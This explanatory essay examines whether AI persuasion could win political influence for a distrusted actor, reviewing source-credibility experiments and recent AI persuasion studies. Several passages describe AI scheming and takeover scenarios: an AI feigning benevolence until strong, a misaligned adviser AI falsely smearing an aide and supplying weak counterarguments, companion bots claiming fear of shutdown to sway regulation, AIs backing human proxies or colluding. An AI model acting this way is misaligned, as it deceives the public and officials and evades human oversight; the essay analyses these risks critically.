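# How AI persuasion could influence politics without a trusted source

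## What trust in a source does and how persuasion is measured

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people think or do through written messages, posts or conversation. Most research on it is about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can argue almost any case in fluent text with many people at once.

Suppose a *leading actor*, meaning a company, state or AI system with AI well ahead of everyone else's, wants to use AI persuasion to gain political influence before the public or officials trust it. People may discount whatever it says openly, but they might still listen to its case from someone else or from a sender they can't identify. How much the leading actor would gain that way depends on how heavily people discount a message because of its source, and on how far AI can move people who do listen. Psychologists have studied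 the discount since the 1940s, while good evidence on AI persuasion is much newer.

### Sponsor, messenger and message

Source credibility is how believable an audience thinks a source is. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* explains that it has two parts, expertise and trustworthiness. A source can have one without the other. For example, a tobacco company's chemist may be an expert on cigarettes but not be trustworthy about them.

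"The source" can also mean more than one party. Suppose a drug company pays a patients' group, and the group's newsletter prints an article against a price cap. The company is the *sponsor*, the party on whose behalf the message goes out, whether or not readers know it. The group is the *messenger*, the party that delivers it to readers. A reader can distrust the company, trust the group and judge the article on its arguments. Classic experiments on credibility put a single name on a text, so they don't separate sponsor from messenger.

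The best known of them is Hovland and Weiss's *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951). They gave Yale history students a booklet of four short articles on disputed questions of the day, such as whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine. They varied the source named at the end of an article without changing its wording. Some students read the submarine article attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 93.7% of the class had rated trustworthy. Others read it attributed to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1.3% had rated trustworthy.

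Hovland and Weiss counted the cases in which a student moved towards the article's position and subtracted those in which a student moved away. The net figure was 23.0% for trusted names and 6.6% for distrusted ones. Students were less persuaded by distrusted sources such as *Pravda* even though they learned the facts about equally well from both, getting 84.0% of the quiz items right for trusted names and 81.5% for distrusted ones. The name also affected how they judged the text. Among students who did not already agree with an article, 50.0% thought its conclusion justified under a trusted name and 36.7% under a distrusted one.

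The main analysis included only 61 students, and the effect varied a lot by topic. On submarines, the figures were 36.0% for the trusted source and 0.0% for the untrusted one. On the future of cinemas, a gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune* magazine.

### The sleeper effect

Hovland and Weiss questioned the same students again four weeks later. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen, leaving the two almost equal at a net 12% and 14%. Psychologists call such a delayed rise the *sleeper effect*. The term came from wartime research on American soldiers, whose opinions had changed more nine weeks after they saw an army propaganda film than five days after.

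The early explanation was that people forget who told them, but more than half of the Yale students could still name the distrusted source after a month. Hovland and Weiss therefore proposed the weaker explanation that a person thinking about submarines no longer spontaneously thinks of *Pravda*, and so remembers the argument without being reminded of the reason to reject it.

Later work gives little support for a strong, dependable sleeper effect, which would let a distrusted leading actor speak in its own name and wait for its message to become more persuasive. Gillig and Greenwald (1974), in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, ran the experiment seven times with 656 people and never saw persuasion by a distrusted source increase over time. They also reviewed the literature and found that no follow-up study had reported a statistically significant increase. They thought the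 effects of trusted and distrusted sources had converged in earlier studies mostly because the trusted source became less persuasive.

Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled the available studies. They separated an *absolute* sleeper effect, in which a distrusted source's message becomes more persuasive over time, from a *relative* one, in which its effect only fades more slowly than that of a trusted source's message. Across studies, persuasion by the distrusted source grew by an average of 0.08 or 0.09 of a standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers spread. That increase is tiny, though probably not zero. The typical experiment had only 27 people in the relevant group, too few to detect even an effect twice that size. The increase was larger when the arguments were strong, when people had the ability or motivation to think about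 them, and when people learned the source after the message instead of before.

A reminder can also bring the discount back. Two years after the Yale study, Kelman and Hovland reminded some of their participants of the source three weeks after the message. *The Effects of Source Credibility* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) reports that a credible source started with an advantage of 0.35 SD over a distrusted one in both groups. By the end, the advantage was 0.75 SD among people who were reminded and 0.02 SD among those who were not. Each group had fewer than a hundred people, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, a sponsor who counts on people no longer connecting a message with its source is at a disadvantage if opponents keep naming the source.

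### Units and study designs

Hovland and Weiss counted the people who changed their opinion, but most of the AI studies ask people how far they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect is the difference in average agreement between a treatment group, which was exposed to the persuasion, and a control group, which was not. A 10-point effect could come from everyone moving a little or a few people moving a lot, so it does not mean that 10% of people changed their minds.

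To compare studies that used different scales, reviewers divide the difference between the two averages by the standard deviation:

effect in SD = (average in group A − average in group B) ÷ SD

The original report gives 36.0% against 0.0% for the submarine article, and Kumkale and colleagues put the gap at 0.83 SD. If answers were spread evenly along a 0 to 100 scale, one SD would be about 29 points, so the gap would be about 24 points. This conversion is rough because real answers cluster.

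Across 53 datasets, Kumkale and colleagues found that a credible source was more persuasive than a distrusted one by 0.35 SD immediately after the message, or about 10 points using the conversion above, and by 0.21 SD about two weeks later. The gap was widest, at 0.75 SD, when people had no existing opinion and no deep knowledge of the subject. It was between 0.24 and 0.33 SD when they already had a view, as on abortion or gun control. A distrusted leading actor would therefore lose the most persuasive power on new or obscure questions, where opinion is least settled.

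These figures compare trusted sources with distrusted ones, but not with a message that has no named source. Hovland and Weiss pointed out that without this neutral baseline, nobody can tell whether Oppenheimer's name helped or *Pravda*'s hurt. Finding out requires experiments in which only some people learn who the sponsor is.

Study design matters as much as units. In a *survey experiment*, researchers recruit participants, usually for pay, and assign them to read a message or hold a conversation, so nearly all of them do. Hovland and Weiss called their participants a "captive audience". In a *field experiment*, people may encounter the message in ordinary life, and many scroll past it. Researchers then often report an *intent-to-treat effect*, the average over everyone assigned to the message, including those who never received it. If a message moves its readers by 10 points and one in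 twenty people assigned to it reads it, the intent-to-treat effect is half a point. Both numbers are correct, but a campaign planner would care mainly about the half-point effect.

### What AI achieves when people listen

The AI results that follow are large, but they all come from people who had agreed to take part in a study. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The model argued for a set position, and the conversation lasted nine minutes on average. The average effect across conditions was 9.4 points. Reading a 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and talking with the same model moved them 2.9 points more. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversational effect remained.

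The aim was to find out what makes a model persuasive, and the answer was mostly how its operators train and instruct it:

- **Post-training**, the further training a model gets after it has learned from a mass of text. The researchers built a second model that predicted how much a given reply would change someone's mind, generated at least twelve candidate replies at each turn and sent the best. This added 2.3 points to open-source models that started from 7.3, but only 0.6 to commercial ones. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, which differed in OpenAI's own post-training, were 3.5 points apart.
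- **Prompting**, the instructions given to the model. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values did less well, the latter worse than a bare request to be persuasive.
- **Model size**. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for the initial training went with a gain of 1.6 points.
- **Personalisation**. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added 0.4 points, and no method of doing so added more than one.

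Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would shift opinions by an average of 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among people who were initially opposed. The more persuasive set-ups had models make more checkable claims, but accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. In the most persuasive set-ups, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The inaccuracies seem to be more a by-product than the cause of the persuasion, since telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

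A lead in general capability does not by itself bring an equal lead in persuasion. The gains from post-training favour whoever knows best how to do it, which can help a leading actor. But the reward method also raised a small open-source model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, level with the GPT-4o of August 2024.

Candidates are a harder test of persuasion than issues because voters tend to know whom they support. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with a model that backed one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. The conversations shifted candidate preference by more than traditional video adverts typically do. They lasted only three to five rounds,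 but about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. According to Nature Asia (2025), facts and policy arguments worked better than talk of a candidate's personality, and the models that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Nature Asia also reported that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect came from *overt persuasion*.

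None of this shows whether AI is more persuasive than a skilled person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using four experiments with 18,978 conversations. Participants exchanged typed messages with a partner without being told whether it was a person or a machine. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters chose the issues and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

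| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 8 more hours, with the AI's replies to study | 9.7 | 4.1 |

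(The last row compares the debaters with the AI in their own round of the study, where it did slightly better than in the pooled results.)

The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its claims per conversation dropped from about 37 to 12 and its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points. The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Much of that advantage would presumably disappear in short posts or text messages, where an AI would be about as persuasive as a champion debater but able to hold any number of conversations at once.

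Participants in this study were poor judges of how accurate their partner's claims were. The share of claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants felt that the partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

The last experiment measured donations, because people can state an opinion on a questionnaire without giving anything up. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI or with a canvasser whose firm had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with a chat about something else, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

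Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months. The small effect that remains from one conversation would therefore matter mainly in a very close contest or if the conversations were repeated. It is also unclear how many people would spend fifteen minutes talking to a political chatbot without being paid.

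The AI in these studies had no reputation of its own, though being part of a research study may have lent it some credibility. The human persuaders it was compared with were also strangers to the audience, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts.

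## The argument that influence does not require being trusted

A chatbot in an experiment starts with no reputation and a listener who has agreed to talk. A leading actor would probably start with a reputation that counts against it, and nobody would have to listen. The argument that it could gain political influence anyway has five premises:

1. AI can write and converse at least as persuasively as the best people.
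2. Audiences respond to what a message says and to whoever seems to be delivering it, so the sponsor does not need a good reputation.
3. Messages can reach the people who matter without the sponsor openly asking for their attention.
4. The sponsor's part stays hidden for long enough.
5. The shifts in opinion add up to political results sooner than the sponsor could have earned trust.

The argument works only if all five premises are true. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, and treats them as independent, should give the whole argument about one chance in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Meeting some premises also makes others less likely to hold. Reaching more people usually takes more accounts, payments and helpers, any of which can reveal the sponsor.

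Suppose ten people know who is behind a campaign, and each has a 1% chance of talking in any given month. The chance that all ten keep quiet for a year is 0.99¹²⁰, or about 30%. If only two people know, it is about 79%. AI helps the sponsor keep the secret because it can do writing that once took an office full of staff, so fewer people need to know. A sponsor that wants to swing one vote needs secrecy only until polling day, but one that wants to keep the power it gains needs secrecy for much longer, or enough power that exposure no longer matters.

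### Who has argued for it

Most writers on the subject defend only part of this argument, and some of them doubt the rest.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI far more capable than people. Social manipulation is one of six "superpowers" that Bostrom thought an AI might use to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a guide written for an online reading group on the book, lists the uses of social manipulation as escaping human control, getting support and encouraging the courses of action the AI wants. In Bostrom's scenario, the AI pretends to be nice while it prepares, and acts openly only once it is strong enough. But Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, so an AI that just matched the best human persuaders would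 fall far short. Bostrom also thought that working through politics might be needlessly slow for an AI that could build its own machines.

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Persuasion Tools*, a Center on Long-Term Risk essay from the time of OpenAI's GPT-3, considers much weaker technology. One of the tools is a "coach" that reads the conversation so far, along with whatever the user knows about the target, and advises the user on what to say next. The target hears only from the user. Kokotajlo argued that a coach would matter even if it made requests only 30% more likely to succeed, and that a 10% rise in the rate at which an idea spreads would be "a big deal". Such gains compound. If each round of sharing reaches 10% more people than it otherwise would, the idea has about 2.6 times the audience after ten rounds (1.1¹⁰), provided that it does not run out of new people and rival ideas get no similar help.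 Even so, Kokotajlo expected the tools to improve gradually and defences to improve too, so that society would reason somewhat worse than before but would not go mad.

Beth Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, described three systems that would count as persuasive:

- A charismatic avatar talks with someone who knows that it may lie and fake evidence. It still has an even chance of becoming the source they trust most for the next few days.
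- A companion forms a bond with its user over some months, and comes to affect their opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would.
- An assistant gives reliable help on everyday matters that its user can check. The user then relies on it for things they can't check, and lets it filter their news.

Barnes estimated a 15% chance that the avatar would become possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, and a 30% chance each for the companion and the assistant. Barnes called these "very made-up numbers".

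All of these systems work by winning trust, so they support the premise about AI's persuasive ability much better than the idea that a sponsor can do without trust. Barnes also expected them to take several years to spread, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use them soon. The essay does help with another weakness in the argument, which is that the effect of a single conversation mostly fades within months. Barnes pointed out that an AI only has to bring people back before the effect wears off. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, likewise expected ongoing relationships with users to make AI more persuasive.

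One of Barnes's scenarios resembles the case of a distrusted company. A company facing regulation it dislikes has its companion bots say they are afraid of being modified or shut down. Users who would ignore a press release from the company might still feel sorry for a companion they talk to every night.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI that wanted power could work through a human proxy, picking someone with political ambitions and helping them take over a country. More realistically, it could back many such people and concentrate on those who make progress. If each had a 5% chance and the chances were independent, backing twenty would give a 64% chance of at least one success. However, any of the twenty might expose the AI, unless they did not know who was helping them. The public would be judging the politician and would have no reason to think about the AI. As evidence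 that this is possible, the essay cites people like Lenin and Napoleon Bonaparte, who took over states with merely human abilities. It names the heads of AI companies as the most obvious early targets, because they tend to expect good things of AI and control products that reach a huge number of people.

The most recent case comes from Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, written for the research organisation Forethought. Linch uses "persuasion" broadly, to include changing what people think *others* believe or will do. If a rumour leads a general to think that all the other generals support a coup, that general may decide to join it, and if enough of them think so, the coup really does have their support. This can happen even if the generals do not trust whoever started the rumour, as long as they misjudge each other's support for the coup.

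Linch's standard for superhuman persuasion is lower than Bostrom's. An AI would have to be substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics, for example, but would not have to hypnotise anyone. In laboratory settings, Linch placed the AIs of mid-2026 between professionals and the very best people, but in the real world only between ordinary people and professionals.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in 2023 that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it had superhuman general intelligence (Tadepalli, 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*). Linch has become somewhat less confident that superhuman persuasion will arrive before AI can fully automate AI research. If that automation comes first, a leading actor will have other ways to gain power and less need to work through public opinion.

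### Gaining influence by earning trust

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay from 2026, argues that AI would gain influence by giving good advice, so that believing it is usually in people's interest, rather than by making a salesman's pitch.

In its main example, an AI raises concerns about an infrastructure bill to a busy politician, who dismisses them, and the state ends up spending $40 million on emergency repairs. The politician learns to listen when the AI objects. Later the AI falsely reports that a longtime adviser is disloyal. The chief of staff happens to mention that the adviser has been absent lately, a think tank publishes graphs that make the adviser's record look poor, and constituents write to demand what the adviser had opposed. The same AI is behind much of this. When the politician asks for evidence on the other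 side, the AI supplies the weakest arguments it can find.

This is *covert persuasion*, which hides the sponsor, the intent or both. Here the politician knows that the advice comes from an AI, so only the intent is hidden. The AI does not need to conceal its link to the message, but it does need a long record of being right, which the five-premise argument is supposed to make unnecessary.

The essay gives two reasons to think that AI could build such a record quickly. First, governments are already adopting AI, and in January 2026 the American defence secretary promised to put leading models on every network in the department. Second, officials who checked everything would work more slowly than those who trusted the AI, which would put them at a competitive disadvantage. But the essay assumes AI systems that outperform people at every remote job and make AI research a hundred times faster.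 With weaker systems, officials would catch more mistakes and have less reason to defer.

The two views overlap more than they seem to. The politician considers the false charge against the adviser out of trust in the AI, but the chief of staff, the think tank and the constituents make it believable. A leading actor could also have a useful product and a bad reputation. Many people dislike a technology company but still follow its directions to the airport. If they come to rely on its chatbot in the same way, they can tell pollsters they distrust the company and still regularly take its advice.

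### Whether trust is removed or moved

The claim that a message "bypasses" trust could mean that it works even though the audience trusts nobody in particular, or that it works because the audience trusts somebody other than the sponsor. Four simple cases, none of which requires AI, show the difference.

The first example is an unsigned leaflet urging people to oppose a new bridge. Readers can't discount it or credit it because of who wrote it. If the writer warns that the bridge will close a certain road and mentions that the plans are on display at the town hall, readers can go and look, so the writer's identity hardly matters. If the writer claims that the mayor took a bribe, readers have no way to check, and some will wonder why the leaflet is unsigned. So the leaflet doesn't rely on trust in its source, but it works best for claims that readers can check or already half believe.

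Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that the easiest way to persuade someone to do something is to show them, with true evidence, that it is in their interest. An AI could search for actions that benefit both the listener and its sponsor, and Binder thinks a sufficiently intelligent one would be far better at this than any person, without manipulating anybody. But this method can get the sponsor only what its audience also has reason to want. A company could use it to win a town's support for a data centre that would cut local taxes, but would need another method if the data centre would only raise the town's electricity bills.

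The audience for a *ghostwritten speech* trusts or distrusts the politician who delivers it and rarely thinks about the writer. The politician is a *human intermediary*, a real person who passes on a sponsor's message, knowingly or not. But the politician has to accept the text first, and will cut anything that looks false or likely to lose votes. The sponsor therefore has to persuade the politician as well as the public, and the politician is usually better informed and has more to lose.

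A forged letter depends on trust even more than an honest one does, because the forger relies on the standing of the supposed author, such as a bishop or general. That person can deny having written it, and a convincing denial both discredits the letter and shows people that somebody is trying to deceive them. Forgery therefore suits a sponsor that needs people to believe something for only a few days.

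A *slanted map* might show every station on one proposed railway line but only half of those on a rival line. Readers do not notice that anyone is trying to persuade them, so they do not ask who drew the map. They still trust maps in general, or this map-maker, whose earlier maps got them where they were going. A chatbot that summarises a bill accurately but omits the best objection to it would work in much the same way.

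Only the leaflet doesn't depend on trust in a source. The other three depend on trust in the politician, the bishop or the map instead of the sponsor. The premise about audiences is therefore right that the sponsor doesn't need a good reputation of its own, but wrong if it means that nobody's reputation matters. A leading actor that people distrust would usually have to borrow, buy, steal or build a reputation elsewhere, which takes time or adds risk.

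"The Last Invention of Man", a story by the physicist Max Tegmark published in *Nautilus* and excerpted from his book *Life 3.0* (2017), gives a sense of how long building trust could take. A secretive team with a superhuman AI sets up a media company that has no public connection to it. Within a year the company adds free news channels, which it deliberately runs at a loss and staffs with excellent journalists. In divided countries the team runs one channel for each political camp, and the channels appear to have different owners. Where it can, it also buys the most influential existing channels through proxies. The team does not start trying to persuade viewers of anything until about two years after the AI's launch, once they trust the channels.

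The story is fiction and proves nothing about what would work. But even with a superhuman AI and more money than any rival broadcaster, Tegmark's team spends about a year earning trust under other names. Hiding its identity lets the team avoid suspicion but saves it little of the work of earning trust. Buying a trusted outlet is quicker, but the audience may stop trusting the outlet and leave if the coverage changes too abruptly.

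### Biased advisers do not rule

Politicians already depend on experts with their own agendas. Military advisers may overstate the threats that the military exists to meet, and economists' political leanings influence their advice. This causes bad decisions, but the advisers have not taken over. They contradict one another, each influences only a few decision-makers, and politicians still do much of the thinking themselves. A persuasive AI might be one more adviser of this kind.

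The best reply is that an AI could have far more reach than any human adviser. In the example from *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, the same system advises the politician, helps the staff, contributes to the think tank's report and filters incoming messages. Advisers who would once have contradicted each other now agree because they have all consulted the same system. The reply is strong if one system dominates a government, but much weaker if the chief of staff and the think tank use competing ones. It is weaker still if the sponsor stays hidden, because a ghostwriter who supplies a few speeches has less influence over a politician than an adviser who is there every day.

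The comparison with human advisers fails altogether in one situation, when events move so fast that politicians cannot follow the issues even with advisers arguing both sides in front of them. They may then have to accept whatever their AI recommends. But the AI's influence would come from being more competent than they are, and it would hardly need to be persuasive.

### Rivals and audiences adapt

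*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* opens with a friend's objection that there is something close to an "efficient market for power". If a new trick worked, others would notice and either copy it or guard against it. A security hole in a computer stays open until someone patches it, whereas people get suspicious when strange things happen around them.

Governments are a particular problem for a company seeking political influence. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. The routes for an AI company's leader add up to only about 8%, mainly because the company's own government can see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. These are largely gut estimates, as nonplus acknowledges,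 but the reasoning behind them is sound. A government can also issue subpoenas and examine bank records, so its investigators may see through a campaign that fools the public.

Defenders of the argument can answer that a government has to want to step in, and that covert persuasion could target that willingness, as in Barnes's story of the companion bots. Kokotajlo's essay adds that past propagandists had to learn from slow and noisy signals, while AI tools could learn constantly from the whole population. The tools might therefore adjust faster than people learn to recognize their tactics. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* points out that an AI could also wait for an opportunity, like the war that gave Lenin his after years of failure.

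It is harder to assess how well rival AIs would protect against this. A competitor's AI could expose the campaign, and its owner would have a strong incentive to let it. But the AIs might collude, or the competitor's AI might never see the relevant messages. A politician who heard the two AIs accuse each other might also side with the more familiar one.

Adaptation would also weaken some routes of influence more than others. In Barnes's pessimistic scenario, bots become so hard to tell from people that the main defence is to doubt that anyone you haven't met in person is real. That doubt would make a thousand invented supporters less useful to a sponsor, and a real mayor or priest who repeated the sponsor's message more useful.

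### No one has been reliably irresistible

Persuasion may have a low limit, just as no amount of intelligence will beat a noughts and crosses player who knows how to force a draw. If some way of talking could make anyone do anything, somebody would probably have found it by now. The CIA looked for one in its MKUltra programme and had little success. Hypnosis works mostly on people who want it to. Beyond a fairly low level of skill, salespeople seem to succeed mainly by finding the right customers and trying many times. Famous politicians tend to rise once, in circumstances that suit them, and rarely repeat that success in a different country or system.

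*Superintelligence 8* quotes a broader version of this point from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who was writing about Bostrom's book. Davis doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had compared the gap between a supercomputer and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse. Davis asked whether it might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse.

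The argument requires only a persuader that is somewhat better than the best human persuaders, can work on many targets at once and can keep trying, not an irresistible one. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that dictators did not succeed by luck alone, since an open and calculating desire for power is far more common among them than among other people. Lenin and Hitler, for example, wrote about their plans years in advance.

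That isn't enough to support the essay's argument. Suppose that one person in 100 million becomes a dictator, and that this kind of ambition is 100 times as common among dictators as in the population. An ambitious person is then 100 times as likely as the average person to become a dictator, but the chance is still only one in a million. Even a thousand proxies chosen at random from such people would almost certainly all fail. To do much better, the AI would have to pick people already close to power, such as party leaders or generals, and help them more than any human adviser could. That may be possible, but the history of successful dictators can't show it, because it leaves out everyone who tried the same things and failed.

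### People are vigilant

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argued in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than most accounts of propaganda imply. They compare a message with what they already believe, weigh the reasons it offers, and ask whether the speaker is competent and means well. Barnes gives an evolutionary reason to expect this. Our ancestors gained from manipulating others and from not being manipulated, so strangers should have few easy ways to change someone's behavior through a short conversation. Barnes also notes that only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017, despite all the money spent on campaigns.

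People can also protect themselves by not paying attention. The subtitle of Tadepalli's article is "AIs can out-debate you, but they can't make you listen". The covert routes are partly an attempt to get around this, since a speech, a news feed or a writing tool already has people's attention for other reasons.

Hiding the sponsor also removes one check, since people can't ask whether a company means well if they don't know it is involved. They can still check other things. A steelworker told that closing the steelworks will be good for the town is likely to object, whether the claim comes from the company, the mayor or a cousin. People may also care more about who is speaking as arguments become easier to produce. Kokotajlo's essay quotes a writer called Benquo, who suggested that people without trusted filters might dismiss clever arguments out of hand and look for signs of group loyalty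 that are hard to fake. An AI's skill at arguing would then matter less than it does now, while access to a respected member of the group would become more important.

People are probably least vigilant on obscure questions, such as a clause in a procurement rule, because they have few beliefs of their own to compare a message with. A distrusted source also loses the most by speaking openly on these questions, so a leading actor would gain the most from hiding its identity when it wanted something few voters had heard of. It might then need to persuade only a handful of officials and their staff.

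## Whether people are harder to persuade when they know the source

A person who gets a message from an AI system may not know that a machine wrote it, that it is meant to change their mind, or who sponsored it. A sponsor can admit one of these facts and hide another. For example, a campaign could say that its chatbot is an AI but not that it instructed the chatbot to argue for a lower speed limit. Hiding a fact helps the sponsor only if knowing it makes people harder to persuade, and recent experiments suggest that some facts have this effect much more than others.

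### Knowing that the speaker is a machine

Telling people that an AI wrote an argument makes little difference to how well it persuades them. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy that few people have strong views on, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved opinion by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The average shift differed by 0.11 points between the AI label and no label, and was 1.04 points larger with the human label than with the AI label. Neither difference was statistically significant, although the study could have missed a difference of about two points. Both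 labels called the author an expert, so messages with a plainer "AI-generated" label might persuade less.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found much the same in conversation. They had GPT-4o argue with 955 people against a conspiracy theory or other poorly supported belief they held. Some participants thought they were talking to an AI, while others had been told only that their partner was an "expert". Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and confidence in the other beliefs by about 5, with no significant difference between the two groups. In the expert group, only 45% clearly described their partner as human and 21% suspected an AI, but excluding those 21% did not change the result.

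A later experiment with a similar design got a different result. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot argue against conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Confidence in the theories fell by about 7 points among people who knew it was a chatbot and by about 13 among people who thought it was a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Participants also saw the supposed human as more neutral. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people care more about the source when their own health is at stake, and that people may have become warier of chatbots since the earlier study. The analysis left out 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. If those people were also harder to persuade, leaving them out would exaggerate the gap, though their initial beliefs were about as strong as everyone else's.

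Believing that a message comes from an AI can also make people more receptive to it, especially when they disagree with it. *Receptive to AI* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025) reports four experiments in which 2,116 people read a message against their own position on a subject such as universal healthcare, vaccination or gun control. Everyone in an experiment read the same text, but people who thought it came from an AI were more open to the other side than people who thought it came from a social media influencer or an advocacy group. Participants also rated AI as less biased and less intent on persuading them than human sources, even human experts. Tormala explains in Walsh's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (2025) that people tend to assume a human opponent is uninformed, biased and just trying to win.

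These experiments mostly measured openness and provided only preliminary evidence that opinions changed. Two of the AIs named in them, Google's Bard and PaLM 2, date from 2023, when people had less experience with chatbots. If AI seems less neutral now, as it did to participants in the COVID-19 experiment, this advantage may be shrinking.

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) offers a different reason why people might give way to an AI. Tomaino and a co-author, S. Jung, had participants discuss matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they came from another person. Those who knew they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. In pilot studies, people described an AI's position as fixed, so they presumably saw little point in trying to change it. However,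 few people care much about when they exercise, and they may be more willing to argue with an AI about abortion or immigration.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* reports a similar pattern in debates. People who thought they had debated an AI moved towards their opponent's position more than people who thought they had debated a human. This is only a correlation, and agreeing with an opponent may have affected people's guesses about whether it was an AI.

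Earlier research often found that people judged content less favourably when they knew it came from an AI. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one study in which people preferred vaccine messages attributed to health authorities over ones labelled as AI-written. In another, people thought an adviser was less competent after learning that it was an AI, but were just as willing to use its advice. Older and newer studies probably disagree partly because they measured different things. Someone can dislike the idea of reading an AI's argument and still find the argument convincing.

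In the two experiments of *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels reduced people's belief in the claims implied by AI-made images by 0.21 and 0.25 SD. A photograph of a flooded street is evidence of a flood only if somebody took it there, while an argument for better flood defences is equally good whoever wrote it. Labels should also reduce belief in personal testimony, because a reader who learns that a machine wrote "As a nurse, I see this every day" no longer has a reason to believe it.

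### Knowing that it is trying to persuade

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared labeling a chatbot as an AI with stating what it is trying to do. In July 2026 they had 1,500 British adults talk with a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 about one of 60 policies. They instructed the chatbot to argue for the policy with facts and evidence, and not to tell people that it was trying to persuade them.

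Before the chat, one group saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge and a sentence explaining that their partner was a chatbot. Another group saw the same card with the position the chatbot would argue for, the instructions it had received, and a warning that it would not admit its aim. Banners repeated the card's main point throughout the conversation. A control group saw no card or banner. The chatbot behaved the same way for everyone because it had no information about what each participant had seen.

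| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy (points) |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| A label saying that the chatbot was an AI | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The results rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction from the AI label alone. The label added little to what people already knew. In every group, 98% or 99% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of the control group remembered seeing a label, though they had not been shown one.

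Revealing the aim cut the effect by about half, with an estimated reduction on all 60 policies. People who knew the aim looked for more flaws in the chatbot's arguments and thought the chatbot was more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose policies on which AI had been especially persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' British study, so the 12.6-point and 6.3-point figures are both probably higher than they would be on a typical issue.

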